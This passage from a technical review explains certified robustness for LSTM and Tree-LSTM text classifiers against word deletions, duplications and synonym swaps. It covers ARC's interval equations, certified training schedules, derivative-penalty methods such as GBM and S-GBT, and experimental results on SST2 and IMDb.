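$$\{(T_1,\delta_1), \dots, (T_n,\delta_n)\}$$

and it contains every text that results from using each $T_k$ at most $\delta_k$ times. If the attacker may delete one stop word, "They are at school" also yields "They at school" and "They are school". A limit of two adds "They school".

All transformations apply to the original text in parallel, so the output of one change can't trigger another. No word can take part in two changes either. For example, if one transformation replaces "nice" with "pleasant" and another swaps adjacent vowels, "This house is nice" can become "This huose is pleasant", but the "ea" in "pleasant" can't be swapped. Like the fixed substitution lists of Jia and colleagues, this prevents a chain of small changes from taking a text far from the original.

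Other certificates for deletions and insertions use edit distance, the smallest number of single deletions, insertions and substitutions that turns one text into another. *CERT-ED* (2024) and *AdaptDel* (2025) certify text classifiers within a given edit distance, and *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) does so for character edits. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also builds on an edit-distance certificate. Edit distance needs no word lists, but it doesn't restrict changes in meaning, so a classifier certified within distance one must give a text the same label even if "good" is replaced with "bad". ARC's transformations cover fewer texts, chosen because they should keep the original label.

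The language predates ARC by a year. Zhang and colleagues first used it for training in 2020, in a system called A3T. A3T computed bounds only for changes that preserve length. It covered deletions and duplications only by searching for harmful examples, so it gave no proof for them. Its bounds also required the first layer to be affine, so Zhang and colleagues listed recurrent networks as a case A3T could not yet handle.

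### The general equations

With deletions and insertions, a position in the altered text no longer corresponds to the same position in the original, so ARC tracks both. Let $m = (m_1,\dots,m_n)$ record how often each transformation has been used. Let $R_{i,j}^{(m)}$ be the set of states the LSTM can be in after reading an altered text of $i$ words that accounts for the first $j$ words of the original, with each $T_k$ used exactly $m_k$ times. (In the ARC paper, Zhang and colleagues write $H$ for these sets. They call a space in which each transformation is used exactly a given number of times a tight perturbation space.)

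To derive an equation for this set, consider the last original word, $x_j$. If no transformation touched it, the LSTM has just read $x_j$ itself. Otherwise $x_j$ is the end of some match of a transformation $T_k$, which covered the last $p_k$ original words and wrote $q_k$ new ones. Write $u_k$ for those $p_k$ words and $m - e_k$ for the counts with one use fewer of $T_k$. Then

$$R_{i,j}^{(m)} = \{\mathrm{LSTM}(x_j, s) : s \in R_{i-1,\,j-1}^{(m)}\} \;\cup \bigcup_{k:\,\varphi_k(u_k)=1} \{\mathrm{LSTM}(z, s) : z \in f_k(u_k),\; s \in R_{i-q_k,\,j-p_k}^{(m-e_k)}\}$$

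where $\mathrm{LSTM}(z,s)$ reads the words of $z$ one after another, starting from state $s$. If $z$ is empty, as it is for a deletion, the state stays the same. The equation also enforces the ban on overlaps: once $T_k$ has used the last $p_k$ original words, everything before it comes from the first $j-p_k$.

Zhang and colleagues call this a memoizing equation because it computes each state once, stores it, and reuses it for every text that begins the same way. The set $F$ of all final states is the union of $R_{i,L}^{(m)}$ over every length $i$ and every combination of counts with $m_k \le \delta_k$.

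ARC then replaces every set by a box and every union by a join:

$$\hat R_{i,j}^{(m)} = \widehat{\mathrm{LSTM}}\big(x_j,\, \hat R_{i-1,\,j-1}^{(m)}\big) \;\sqcup \bigsqcup_{k:\,\varphi_k(u_k)=1} \widehat{\mathrm{LSTM}}\big(\alpha(f_k(u_k)),\, \hat R_{i-q_k,\,j-p_k}^{(m-e_k)}\big)$$

$$\hat F = \bigsqcup_{m}\, \bigsqcup_{i}\, \hat R_{i,L}^{(m)}$$

The symbol $\alpha$ stands for the smallest box around a set of word sequences. If the replacements are several words long, $\alpha$ gives one box per word position, so it also covers sequences that take their first word from one replacement and their second from another. If substitutions are the only transformation, $i$ always equals $j$, and the equation reduces to the recursion for counting substitutions.

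### A worked example: "to the movie"

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with the text "to the movie". The attacker may delete at most one word, either "to" or "the", and may make at most one substitution, replacing "movie" with "film" or "movies". That gives three choices for the deletion (none, "to" or "the") and three for the last word, so the perturbation space has nine texts. For each combination of deletion and substitution counts, the table lists the altered texts whose states the set contains.

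| Deletions, replacements | Original read up to "to" | Up to "to the" | Up to "to the movie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | to | to the | to the movie |
| 1, 0 | (empty text) | the; to | the movie; to movie |
| 0, 1 | | | to the film; to the movies |
| 1, 1 | | | the film; the movies; to film; to movies |

The entry "the; to" contains two states. The state for "the" comes from deleting "to" and then reading "the" after the empty text. The state for "to" comes from deleting "the", so it is copied from the row above without computation.

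Running the LSTM on each of the nine texts separately takes 21 steps. Six of the texts begin with "to", and three of those continue with "the". The other three texts begin with "the". If we store the states after "to", "to the" and "the", we need only 12 steps, three for the stored states and one for each final word. ARC needs seven interval steps, because it puts "film" and "movies" in one box and continues from the states after "the" and "to" in another.

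Joining hidden states into one interval adds states that no text reaches. If the state is (0.3, 0.2) after "the" and (0.1, 0.4) after "to", their join also contains (0.3, 0.4), and the next interval step propagates that point along with the reachable ones.

The final join over the four rows can add more such states, but it leaves the output layer only one box to process. For a certificate, one could instead pass the four final boxes through the output layer separately and require the correct label from each. This would prove the same thing from smaller sets.

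### Why the boxes stay few when the states do not

Storing shared beginnings saves work, but in general the exact equations still have to compute a final state for every distinct text. The last column of the table contains nine states, one for each text. For a string of 300 characters with up to four deletions and one keyboard substitution, Zhang and colleagues counted 20,252,321,116 variants. A box takes up the same memory however many states it contains. Zero to four deletions and zero or one substitution give $5 \times 2 = 10$ combinations of counts, so ARC would keep at most 3,010 boxes, ten for each prefix of the string, including the empty one.

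Zhang and colleagues prove both that this is sound and that it is cheap. Their theorem states that

$$F \subseteq \hat F$$

and that computing $\hat F$ takes $O(L \cdot n \cdot \prod_k \delta_k)$ evaluations of the LSTM cell. The proof of soundness has two parts. An induction over $i$, $j$ and the counts shows that the exact equations produce the final states of the permitted texts and nothing else, since every last word is either untouched or part of exactly one match. Since each box operation is itself sound, replacing the exact operations by boxes loses none of these states.

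The cost would appear to grow with the square of the length, since $i$ and $j$ can each take about $L$ values. But most of these pairs are impossible. Each use of $T_k$ changes the length of the text by $q_k - p_k$, so the set $R_{i,j}^{(m)}$ can be non-empty only if

$$i = j + \sum_k m_k\,(q_k - p_k)$$

If an attacker has made only one deletion, three original words correspond to two altered ones. The counts and $j$ determine $i$, so there are at most $L+1$ boxes for each combination of counts. To fill a box, ARC reads one original word and, for each matching transformation, its $q_k$ new words, so the work per box depends on the transformations and not on the length of the text.

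The number of combinations is actually $\prod_k (\delta_k+1)$, because each count can also be zero. This hardly matters for two or three transformations, but with ten transformations that can each be used once, the product in the theorem is 1 while there are 1,024 combinations. The richest space Zhang and colleagues tested has four transformations for film reviews, each used at most once, and up to two synonym swaps. It has $2^4 \times 3 = 48$ combinations, which are easy to handle. For a language with dozens of transformations, the method would need a shared limit or some other way to merge counts.

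The general program accepts any transformations, but it is slower than programs written for particular transformations, which make full use of a graphics card. Except for the film-review space, the experiments used such specific programs for deleting stop words, duplicating words and swapping synonyms.

### Networks that read backwards, or look at every state

For the backward half of a bidirectional LSTM, ARC reverses the transformations along with the text. The reversed match function restores the words to their normal order and applies $\varphi$, and the reversed replace function returns each replacement in reverse order. For example, if a transformation can replace "one of the most" with "the most", its reversed version can replace "most the of one" with "most the". The equations then apply unchanged.

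Some LSTMs use attention, which computes a weighted average of the states at all positions, so a proof must bound the state after every $i$ words of the altered text. The union of $R_{i,j}^{(m)}$ over all $j$ and $m$ misses some of these states, because the sets contain only states reached by completed transformations. Suppose that an attacker may swap "to the" into "the to". After one word, the LSTM has read either "to" or "the", but the swap is complete only after two words, so none of the sets includes the state after "the" alone.

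The missing states come from reading only the first part of a replacement. For each transformation that writes at least two words, and each $l$ from 1 to $q_k - 1$, we add

$$\{\mathrm{LSTM}(z_{1:l}, s) : z \in f_k(u_k),\; s \in R_{i-l,\,j-p_k}^{(m-e_k)}\}$$

where $z_{1:l}$ is the first $l$ words of $z$. The recursion that Zhang and colleagues print is slightly looser than this. It continues from unfinished states as well as finished ones, so in "to the movie" it also lets "movie" follow the half-finished "the", although no permitted text starts with "the movie" when the swap is the only change. The result is still sound, but the boxes can be wider than necessary. The number of cell evaluations in their theorem grows by a factor of the longest replacement.

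A network that averages its hidden vectors needs the same boxes as one with attention. In both cases, part of the benefit of counting is lost because the box for position $i$ joins all the counts. The attention layer can then combine a state at position 5 from a text that used its only swap on word 3 with a state at position 9 from a text that used it on word 8. The limit on swaps still narrows each box, but it is no longer enforced across positions.

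### Trees

A Tree-LSTM follows the grammatical structure of a sentence instead of its word order. Each leaf of the tree reads one word, and each inner node combines the states of its two children. ARC keeps a box for each node and each combination of counts, covering all altered versions of the subtree below that node.

Since neither child comes before the other, the number of changes used so far is no longer enough. Changes in the left subtree and in the right subtree have to add up to the total, so an inner node $v$ with children $v_1$ and $v_2$ tries every way of dividing them:

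$$R_v^{(m)} = \bigcup_{m' \le m} \{\mathrm{TreeLSTM}(s_1, s_2) : s_1 \in R_{v_1}^{(m')},\; s_2 \in R_{v_2}^{(m-m')}\}$$

If two transformations can each be used at most twice, there are nine combinations of counts and 36 ways in total to split them between a node's two children. In general, the computation per node grows with the square of $\prod_k \delta_k$, but total computation grows only linearly with the size of the tree.

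Changes to a text become changes to the tree. Replacing a word changes only the input at its leaf. Duplicating a word turns its leaf into a node with two identical children. Deletion is harder to handle because removing a leaf moves its sibling into the parent's place. If a subtree consists entirely of stop words and has no more words than the attacker may delete, the attacker can remove all of it, so the parent's set of possible states must also include the states of its other child alone. Zhang and colleagues give equations for these three changes, not for arbitrary transformations of trees.

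### The budget programme of Xu and colleagues

A year before ARC, Xu and colleagues handled a limit on synonym swaps with a recursion that looks much the same. They begin with a linear lower bound on the network's output, consisting of a number $b$ and a weight vector $a_t$ for each position, such that

$$\text{score} \;\ge\; b + \sum_{t=1}^{L} a_t^\top \phi(w_t)$$

for every permitted text $w_1,\dots,w_L$, where $\phi(w)$ is the vector of word $w$. The next task is to find the smallest value of the right-hand side when at most $\delta$ words differ from the original. Let $g_{t,m}$ be the smallest value of $b$ plus the first $t$ terms with exactly $m$ swaps. Then $g_{0,0} = b$ and

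$$g_{t,m} = \min\Big( g_{t-1,m} + a_t^\top \phi(x_t),\;\; g_{t-1,m-1} + \min_{w \in A_t} a_t^\top \phi(w) \Big)$$

and the bound is the smallest of $g_{L,0}, \dots, g_{L,\delta}$. Take three words with terms 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, whose lowest possible values after a swap are −0.1, 0.1 and −0.3, and let $b = 0$. The original text gives 1.1. Swapping the third word lowers this the most, to 0.4, and swapping the first as well brings it to −0.2. If a positive score means the correct label, the bound certifies the text against one swap but not against two.

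In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues call this a special case of ARC and describe $g_{t,m}$ as equivalent to ARC's box after $t$ words with $m$ swaps. This is true of the perturbation spaces, since ARC can also express every limit on synonym swaps, but the computations differ. ARC's boxes contain states of the LSTM, whereas $g_{t,m}$ is a partial sum of a bound on the final score and doesn't bound any state of the network. The two coincide only if we treat the running sum as the state of a much simpler recurrent network that adds a number for each word. The lower end of ARC's box for that network is exactly $g_{t,m}$.

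The programme of Xu and colleagues finds the true minimum of the linear bound, so it has no equivalent of the states that ARC's joins add. All the looseness is in the linear bound, which the verifier has to derive first. In the variant they used for training, the verifier derives the bound using intermediate boxes from plain IBP, which are computed without the limit on substitutions, so the limit applies only at the final step. In ARC, the limit affects every box from the first word on. The programme also works for any network that has a linear bound in its word vectors, and Xu and colleagues applied it to a Transformer as well as an LSTM. But it needs one term per original position, so it can't handle deletions or insertions.

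In their experiments on short sentences from film reviews, they trained one LSTM with linear bounds that allowed for a single swap. Its certified accuracy fell from 77.3% with one swap to 72.0% with six. They trained and certified another LSTM with plain IBP, which doesn't use the limit on swaps, so its certified accuracy was 78.2% at every limit from one to six. That was higher than the first LSTM's throughout, so the training method mattered more here than whether the bound counted swaps.

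## How are LSTMs trained so that their bounds stay narrow?

Interval bounds certify almost nothing about an ordinarily trained LSTM, even on texts where it is robust. Certified training addresses this by changing the network rather than the verifier. At every training step, it computes the interval bounds and adjusts the weights to improve the worst case within them. Jia and colleagues used it to train the first networks provably robust to the whole family of word substitutions, raising an LSTM's certified accuracy on IMDb from zero to 63%.

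### The training objective

Let $\mathcal L(x,y)$ be the ordinary loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. The interval pass bounds the scores of every text in $B(x)$, and the worst scores inside those bounds give a number $\overline{\mathcal L}(x,y)$ that is at least as large as the loss on any variant. Jia and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the two over the training set $D$:

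$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D} (1-\kappa)\,\mathcal L(x,y) + \kappa\,\overline{\mathcal L}(x,y)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1. With a single score $s$ and the correct label "positive", the loss is $\log(1+e^{-s})$, which falls as $s$ rises, so the lowest score in the final box gives the upper bound. In the two-word LSTM with a bias of 0.1, the original text scores 0.090 and the lowest score in the box is 0.012. The ordinary loss is then 0.649 and the bound 0.687, and with $\kappa = 0.8$, the value Jia and colleagues used on IMDb, the weighted loss is 0.680. Training software can differentiate the bound like any other output, because the interval rules consist of additions, multiplications, minima and maxima.

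At the start of training, the boxes of a long text are so wide that the bound gives little guidance. Jia and colleagues therefore follow Gowal and colleagues in starting with small boxes and widening them. They pull both ends of each word's box towards the original word's vector by a factor $\epsilon$:

$$\underline{x}_{t,j} \leftarrow \phi(x_t)_j - \epsilon\,\big(\phi(x_t)_j - \underline{x}_{t,j}\big), \qquad \overline{x}_{t,j} \leftarrow \phi(x_t)_j + \epsilon\,\big(\overline{x}_{t,j} - \phi(x_t)_j\big)$$

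The box is a single point at $\epsilon = 0$, where training is ordinary, and covers the whole substitution set at $\epsilon = 1$. For the IMDb LSTM, $\epsilon$ rises linearly to 1 over 20 epochs (passes through the training data) while $\kappa$ rises from 0 to 0.8. Training then continues with both at their final values, and only these last epochs use the perturbation space that the certificate will cover.

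Jia and colleagues tested the schedule by holding one or both quantities fixed, and measured certified accuracy on 1,000 development reviews.

| Schedule | LSTM | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Both rise | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| $\kappa$ fixed, boxes widen | 63.0% | 74.5% |
| Boxes at full size, $\kappa$ rises | 43.7% | 67.6% |
| Both fixed | 62.0% | 65.3% |

They conclude that slow widening is important. The table supports this for the CNN (convolutional network), both when $\kappa$ started at zero and when it was fixed. For the LSTM, slow widening mattered a great deal when $\kappa$ started at zero but hardly at all when $\kappa$ was fixed, where the difference was one point on 1,000 reviews, which is within sampling error. Perhaps a small $\kappa$ lets the LSTM first settle into an ordinary solution, whose full-sized boxes are then too loose for later training to tighten, but the experiment doesn't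 test this.

Zhang and colleagues train ARC on nearly the same schedule but replace the plain interval bound with ARC's. They raise the weight of the bound and the size of the synonym boxes together, over 16 epochs on short review sentences and 20 on IMDb, and then train for another 8 or 10 epochs at the final values. For substitutions alone, they keep the final weight of 0.8. For mixed transformations, they tune it between 0.5 and 1.0 for LSTMs and between 0.05 and 0.10 for Tree-LSTMs.

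### Reshaping the word vectors

Some looseness arises before the LSTM does anything, when the verifier draws a box around a word and its synonyms. Standard word vectors, such as the 300-dimensional GloVe vectors that Jia and colleagues started from, are not arranged to fit in boxes. So they inserted a layer that transforms each word on its own:

$$\phi(w) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(g(\phi^{\text{pre}}(w))\big)$$

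Here $\phi^{\text{pre}}(w)$ is the fixed GloVe vector, $g$ is a linear map that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces negative coordinates with zero. The verifier computes the box around a word's synonyms after this layer, so training can rotate and stretch the space so that synonyms fill more of their box, or shrink the directions in which they differ.

The CNN depended on this layer. When Jia and colleagues removed it, or kept it but drew the boxes around the GloVe vectors before applying it, they could not get above 52.2% certified accuracy on development reviews. That is barely better than a network that labels every review positive, which is perfectly robust and scores about 50% because half of IMDb's reviews are positive.

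Jia and colleagues also measured the boxes directly, dividing each coordinate's width by its standard deviation over the vocabulary so that shrinking the whole space would not count as narrowing. After certified training, the CNN's transformed vectors gave a narrower box than the GloVe vectors for 78.2% of the words that have neighbours, compared with 54.5% after ordinary training. They saw the same pattern in their other architectures.

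### What the pressure does to weights and gates

Narrow bounds on the inputs help little if later layers widen them. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) worked out how training prevents this in a simpler case, a network of linear layers. Suppose an input reaches an output through two hidden units, and the products of the weights along the two paths are 3 and −2. Raising the input by 1 raises the output by only 1, because the paths partly cancel. Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses the absolute values of the weights at each layer, so it gives a change of 5. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the width of the best possible box divided by the width of the IBP box, which is 0.2 here.

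For two layers with matrices $W^{(1)}$ and $W^{(2)}$, the two radii under an input radius $r$ are

$$\big|W^{(2)}W^{(1)}\big|\,r \quad\text{(best box)}, \qquad \big|W^{(2)}\big|\,\big|W^{(1)}\big|\,r \quad\text{(IBP)}$$

The two boxes agree for every input box exactly when, for each pair of an input and an output, all nonzero paths between them have the same sign. If the combined matrix is $d \times d$ and no weight is zero, this condition leaves only $2d-1$ of the $d^2$ signs free, or 199 of 10,000 when $d = 100$. Mao and colleagues prove that in linear networks tightness falls exponentially with depth at initialisation and that IBP training raises it. In experiments on ReLU image classifiers, IBP training made the two boxes nearly agree but lowered clean accuracy, while training without IBP barely changed the tightness.

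These results may also explain why the LSTM trained with plain IBP in the previous section certified more than the one trained with linear bounds. Mao and colleagues note that IBP training also consistently beats training with more precise bounds for image classifiers. They cite Jovanović and colleagues (2022), who attribute this to the harder optimisation problems that precise bounds create.

Mao and colleagues did not study gates, so for LSTMs the rest is inferred from the interval rules. An LSTM applies the same recurrent matrices $U$ at every word, so mixed signs in $U$ can loosen the bounds at every step. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM with two units and constant gates where this happens. Its real states converge, but mixed signs in the recurrent matrix keep the box that bounds them at least 0.94 wide in the limit, however small the changes to the input. Certified training should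 therefore favour recurrent weights that are small or whose signs agree.

Training for narrow bounds should also push gates towards the flat ends of the sigmoid. If a gate's input ranges from −1 to 1, the gate ranges from 0.269 to 0.731. If the input ranges from 3 to 5 instead, the gate ranges from 0.953 to 0.993, which is less than a tenth as wide. An input gate near zero lets little of the width of a word's box into the cell vector.

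Training an LSTM for narrow bounds can make it remember less, because a lower forget gate narrows the cell box but also erases more of what the LSTM has read. If the gate is constant at 0.9 and each word adds the same width to the box, the total width approaches ten times what one word adds. With the gate at 0.5, it approaches only twice that amount.

### The IMDb experiments

Jia and colleagues compared three kinds of network on 1,000 random IMDb test reviews. The bag-of-words network averages the word vectors and ignores word order, the CNN processes short runs of words, and the LSTM processes the review in both directions. They trained each kind with ordinary training, certified training, and data augmentation, which adds four random variants of every training review. The attack was a genetic search with a population of 60, run for 40 rounds. Each entry in the table gives attack accuracy,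 then certified accuracy.

| Training | Bag of words | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.6% / 0.8% | 7.9% / 0.1% | 6.9% / 0.0% |
| Data augmentation | 34.6% / 3.5% | 35.2% / 0.3% | 33.0% / 0.0% |
| Certified training | 70.5% / 68.9% | 75.0% / 74.2% | 64.7% / 63.0% |

Data augmentation made the LSTM much harder to attack but did not improve its certified accuracy. Certified training improved both its accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy, and brought them within two points of each other. The LSTM's true robust accuracy on those reviews therefore lies between 63.0% and 64.7%, which is well below the CNN's and also below that of the network that ignores word order.

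Jia and colleagues suggest that IBP bounds may be loose for recurrent networks because looseness can grow along their long computation paths. The LSTM's certified accuracy is 11.2 points below the CNN's, but even a perfect verifier could raise it by at most 1.7 points. Most of the gap therefore exists because the LSTM is less robust than the CNN, not because the bounds on the finished LSTM are loose. If long paths are the cause, they must reduce robustness during training, when loose bounds restrict the weights more than true robustness would require.

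The CNN's drop in clean accuracy, from 89% to 81%, fits that account. Jia and colleagues don't report both figures for the LSTM, but Zhang and colleagues later trained a bidirectional LSTM by the same method and measured 76.8% clean accuracy. The certified CNN also underfitted. It classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, which is below the ordinary CNN's accuracy on unseen reviews, and making it wider or deeper didn't help. Jia and colleagues could trade robustness against clean accuracy by varying the final $\kappa$ between 0.01 and 1. Requiring less robustness during training also helps, as the LSTM that Zhang and colleagues trained against a single swap kept 87.7% clean accuracy.

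The ordinary CNN had been more than 70% confident in the right answer on 92% of the development reviews that the attack flipped, compared with only 14% for the certified CNN. The attack often changed the ordinary CNN's predictions by accumulating many small changes. Certified training nearly eliminated these cases, and the attack either flipped the certified CNN's prediction by changing a couple of words or failed.

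An epoch of certified training took two to four times as long as an ordinary one, depending on the architecture. The slow schedule also adds to the total training time because it requires many epochs.

### Can a certified LSTM still remember?

If narrow bounds discourage memory, certified training might produce LSTMs that barely use their recurrence. Jia and colleagues tested this with an artificial task. The input is a sequence of 3 to 10 words, and the label is 1 if the first word equals the last and 0 otherwise. The attacker may replace each word in between with any word in the vocabulary. The LSTM reads from left to right, and a small two-layer network predicts the label from the final hidden vector alone, so the LSTM must remember the first word while reading up to eight words that the attacker can change.

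After training on 4,000 random sequences, the LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences. It could do this by reserving some units for the first word, with forget gates near 1 and input gates near 0, and overwriting the others at every step. Jia and colleagues don't report whether the gates behaved this way.

To reach such a solution, the LSTM, which had 300-dimensional hidden vectors, was trained for 50 epochs on the ordinary loss alone, then for 50 more while $\epsilon$ was raised to 1 and $\kappa$ to 0.5, and then for 17 at those values. Without the ordinary epochs at the start, training got stuck in poor solutions. The experiment shows that an LSTM can combine narrow boxes with memory over ten words. An IMDb review can be hundreds of words long, and its label depends on many words that the attacker may change, so the result is weak evidence that training will find a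 comparable solution there.

### Penalising the derivatives instead

A newer approach leaves out the interval pass over the text and penalises how strongly the LSTM's output can react to its inputs. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, do this with a Growth Bound Matrix (GBM). Let $z = (x_t, h_{t-1}, c_{t-1})$ collect all inputs of one LSTM step, and let $Z$ be a box of allowed values for them. A matrix $M$ is a GBM for the step if

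$$\left|\frac{\partial h_{t,m}}{\partial z_j}(z)\right| \le M_{mj} \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

for every hidden coordinate $m$ and every input coordinate $j$. By the mean value theorem, changing the inputs from $z$ to $z'$ within $Z$ then changes the hidden vector by a limited amount:

$$|h_{t,m}(z') - h_{t,m}(z)| \le \sum_j M_{mj}\,|z'_j - z_j|$$

The derivatives follow from the LSTM equations. Omitting the time index on everything from the current step, the derivatives for the old cell value and for coordinate $j$ of the word are

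$$\frac{\partial h_m}{\partial c_{t-1,m}} = o_m\, f_m\,(1-\tanh^2 c_m)$$

$$\frac{\partial h_m}{\partial x_j} = W^o_{mj}\,o_m(1-o_m)\tanh c_m + o_m(1-\tanh^2 c_m)\,\frac{\partial c_m}{\partial x_j}$$

$$\frac{\partial c_m}{\partial x_j} = W^f_{mj}\,f_m(1-f_m)\,c_{t-1,m} + W^i_{mj}\,i_m(1-i_m)\,\tilde c_m + W^c_{mj}\,i_m(1-\tilde c_m^2)$$

For the old hidden vector, the matrices $U$ replace $W$. Bouri and Saoud bound each factor over $Z$ with interval arithmetic and take the largest absolute value as $M_{mj}$. They then train on $(1-\beta)\,\mathcal L + \beta\sum_{m,j} M_{mj}$, where $\beta$ balances the two terms. The factors $f(1-f)$, $i(1-i)$ and $o(1-o)$ are zero when the gates are fully open or closed, so the penalty encourages small weights and saturated gates, as interval training should also do.

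In the second step of the two-word LSTM, over the boxes from the earlier example, the derivatives of $h_2$ are at most 0.534 for $c_1$, 0.174 for $h_1$ and 0.106 for the second word. These inputs can differ from their values on the original text by at most 0.269, 0.165 and 0.5. The products add up to 0.226, so $h_2$ lies within 0.226 of its original value of −0.010, between −0.236 and 0.216. The interval box ran from −0.088 to 0.175, and the real values from −0.014 to 0.124. The derivative bound is looser than the interval box here, partly because it allows equal movement in both directions.

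Bouri and Saoud compute the penalty only for the last LSTM step in each reading direction, since all steps share their weights. This makes training fast, with an IMDb epoch taking 25 seconds, against 4 minutes 53 seconds for IBP training. But a bound on the last step alone can't certify a text, because the earlier words affect that step through $h_{t-1}$ and $c_{t-1}$, and a proof must also bound how far those can move. One could bound every step in turn, using a similar matrix for the cell vector, and compare the result with the classifier's margin, but the paper's accuracies don't come from such a calculation.

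These figures are all accuracies under attack, measured on random samples of 500 or 1,000 test texts. Bouri and Saoud write that GBM achieves 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDb, 16.7 points more than IBP. Both results come from attacking the bidirectional LSTM with particle swarm optimisation (PSO), a search that draws its replacements from a dictionary of meaning components. The same network's accuracy was 77.8% under the genetic attack and 76.8% under a greedy attack with WordNet synonyms, so 84.3% can't be a lower bound on its robustness to all three kinds of substitution.

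The results are still good as evidence about attacks. GBM training kept 89.6% clean accuracy, slightly more than ordinary training, while the IBP-trained LSTM had 77.6%. However, the figures of Jia and colleagues show that a proof covers nearly every text that survives the attack on the IBP network. The share that a proof could cover for the GBM network is still unknown.

### Adding the second derivatives

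A network's slope can be small at one point and steep nearby. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, therefore also penalise curvature. Their Smooth Growth Bound Tensor $T$ bounds the second derivatives, so that $|\partial^2 h_m / \partial z_j \partial z_k| \le T_{mjk}$ throughout $Z$. With $\delta = z' - z$, they prove

$$|h_m(z') - h_m(z)| \le \sum_j M_{mj}|\delta_j| + \tfrac12 \sum_{j,k} T_{mjk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

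and add the sums of the entries of $M$ and $T$ to the loss, each with its own weight.

They describe the resulting certificates as tighter, but the inequality is weaker than the one for GBM, because the first sum is already a valid bound and the second can only add to it. For example, the function $z^2$ rises by 1 between 0 and 1, where its first derivative is at most 2 and its second derivative is 2. The GBM bound allows a change of 2, and the new bound allows 3. A second-order bound helps if it uses the slope at the starting point instead of the largest slope anywhere. Here the starting slope is 0, so the bound would be exactly 1. The proof begins with the starting slope but then replaces it with the largest slope.

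The printed formula for the LSTM also omits a term. The cell vector contains the product $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$, so its mixed second derivative in the word and the old cell value includes $W^f_{mj} f_m(1-f_m)$. Without this term, the corresponding entries of $T$ can be too small to be sound. The penalty could still make a network smoother despite both problems, and experiments can test whether it does.

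The experiments again measure how well the networks withstand attacks, but the main comparison mixes two scales. Bouri and colleagues count only texts that the network classified correctly before the attack, while the GBM figures they repeat come from random test texts. Multiplying Bouri and colleagues' own figures by clean accuracy puts both sets on roughly the same scale. The table shows the adjusted figures for the bidirectional LSTM under the PSO attack. The second dataset, Yahoo! Answers, is a ten-topic classification task.

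| Training | IMDb, clean | IMDb, attacked | Yahoo!, clean | Yahoo!, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.3% | 74.7% | 6.5% |
| IBP | 77.6% | 67.6% | 54.3% | 47.0% |
| GBM | 89.6% | 84.3% | 73.0% | 68.6% |
| S-GBT, as reported | 88.4% | 92.4% | 66.4% | 89.8% |
| S-GBT, as a share of all texts | 88.4% | about 81.7% | 66.4% | about 59.6% |

Measured as a share of all texts, S-GBT scores lower than GBM on both datasets. The S-GBT paper's most prominent result, 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo!, is also a survival rate under PSO, for a CNN with 63.3% clean accuracy. It corresponds to about 57% of all texts, compared with 67.3% for the GBM-trained CNN, so S-GBT is about ten points lower than GBM, although the paper reports a gain of 23.4 points.

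## How much does ARC certify, and how close is that to the truth?

Attack accuracies, such as those Bouri and colleagues report, are only upper bounds on a network's true robustness, and certified accuracies are only lower bounds, so the true value is usually unknown. ARC's experiments are a rare exception, because Zhang and colleagues mostly chose perturbation spaces small enough to run each network on every text in them. They report the resulting exhaustive accuracy beside the certified accuracy.

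Most of the experiments use SST2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. The Tree-LSTMs need grammatical trees, so they use SST, a version of the same collection with trees and five labels. The experiments on longer reviews use IMDb. The networks are small, with 100 numbers each in the hidden and cell vectors.

The attacker may delete stop words, duplicate any word, or replace words with synonyms. Each of the three main perturbation spaces combines two of these transformations and allows up to two uses of each. Zhang and colleagues compare ARC with ordinary training, data augmentation and HotFlip training, which adds altered texts that the HotFlip attack finds. They also use HotFlip to measure accuracy under attack, counting a sentence as correct if the network correctly classifies the original and the attack's five most promising variants.

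### The same bounds on different networks

The table gives the results for an LSTM on SST2 with up to two deletions and two synonyms.

| Training | Clean | Attack | Exhaustive | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 71.9% | 68.9% | 4.6% |
| Data augmentation | 84.0% | 77.0% | 74.4% | 5.5% |
| HotFlip | 84.0% | 78.7% | 74.6% | 4.3% |
| ARC | 82.5% | 77.8% | 77.0% | 72.5% |

Compared with ordinary training, ARC raised the true robust accuracy by 8.1 points and the certified accuracy by 67.9 points. So the ordinary LSTM must already have been robust on most of the newly certified sentences, but its boxes were too wide to prove it. The proof succeeds on 94% of the sentences where the ARC-trained LSTM is robust, but on only 7% of those where the ordinary LSTM is robust.

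The accuracy of ARC's bounds depends on the network. The HotFlip-trained LSTM is nearly as robust as the ARC-trained one, but ARC can prove almost none of that robustness. Tighter bounds can prove some of what ARC misses on such networks. On 100 sentences with up to three swaps, POPQORN, a much slower verifier, certified 28% for an ordinarily trained LSTM, while ARC certified 5%.

Some of the width of the intervals comes from the word vectors. Huang and colleagues tested convolutional networks on the same kind of sentences and found that interval bounds verified up to 33.2% more examples when they replaced GloVe vectors with counter-fitted ones, which put synonyms close together. The largest gain was for an ordinarily trained network facing one swap.

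ARC training minimises the same bound that ARC later uses to certify the network. The certificates are still valid because the bound is sound whatever the weights are, and the enumeration checks them independently. But the 4.5-point gap between certified and exhaustive accuracy applies only to networks trained this way. Anyone with an LSTM already in use would have to retrain it before ARC could prove much about it, and training this way lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points here.

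### Duplications, trees and bidirectional networks

The next table covers the ARC-trained networks in all three spaces. The last column is the share of robust sentences that ARC certifies, calculated as certified accuracy divided by exhaustive accuracy.

| Network | Allowed changes, two of each | Clean | Exhaustive | Certified | Share proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Deletions, synonyms | 82.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% | 94% |
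| LSTM | Duplications, synonyms | 80.2% | 64.0% | 58.7% | 92% |
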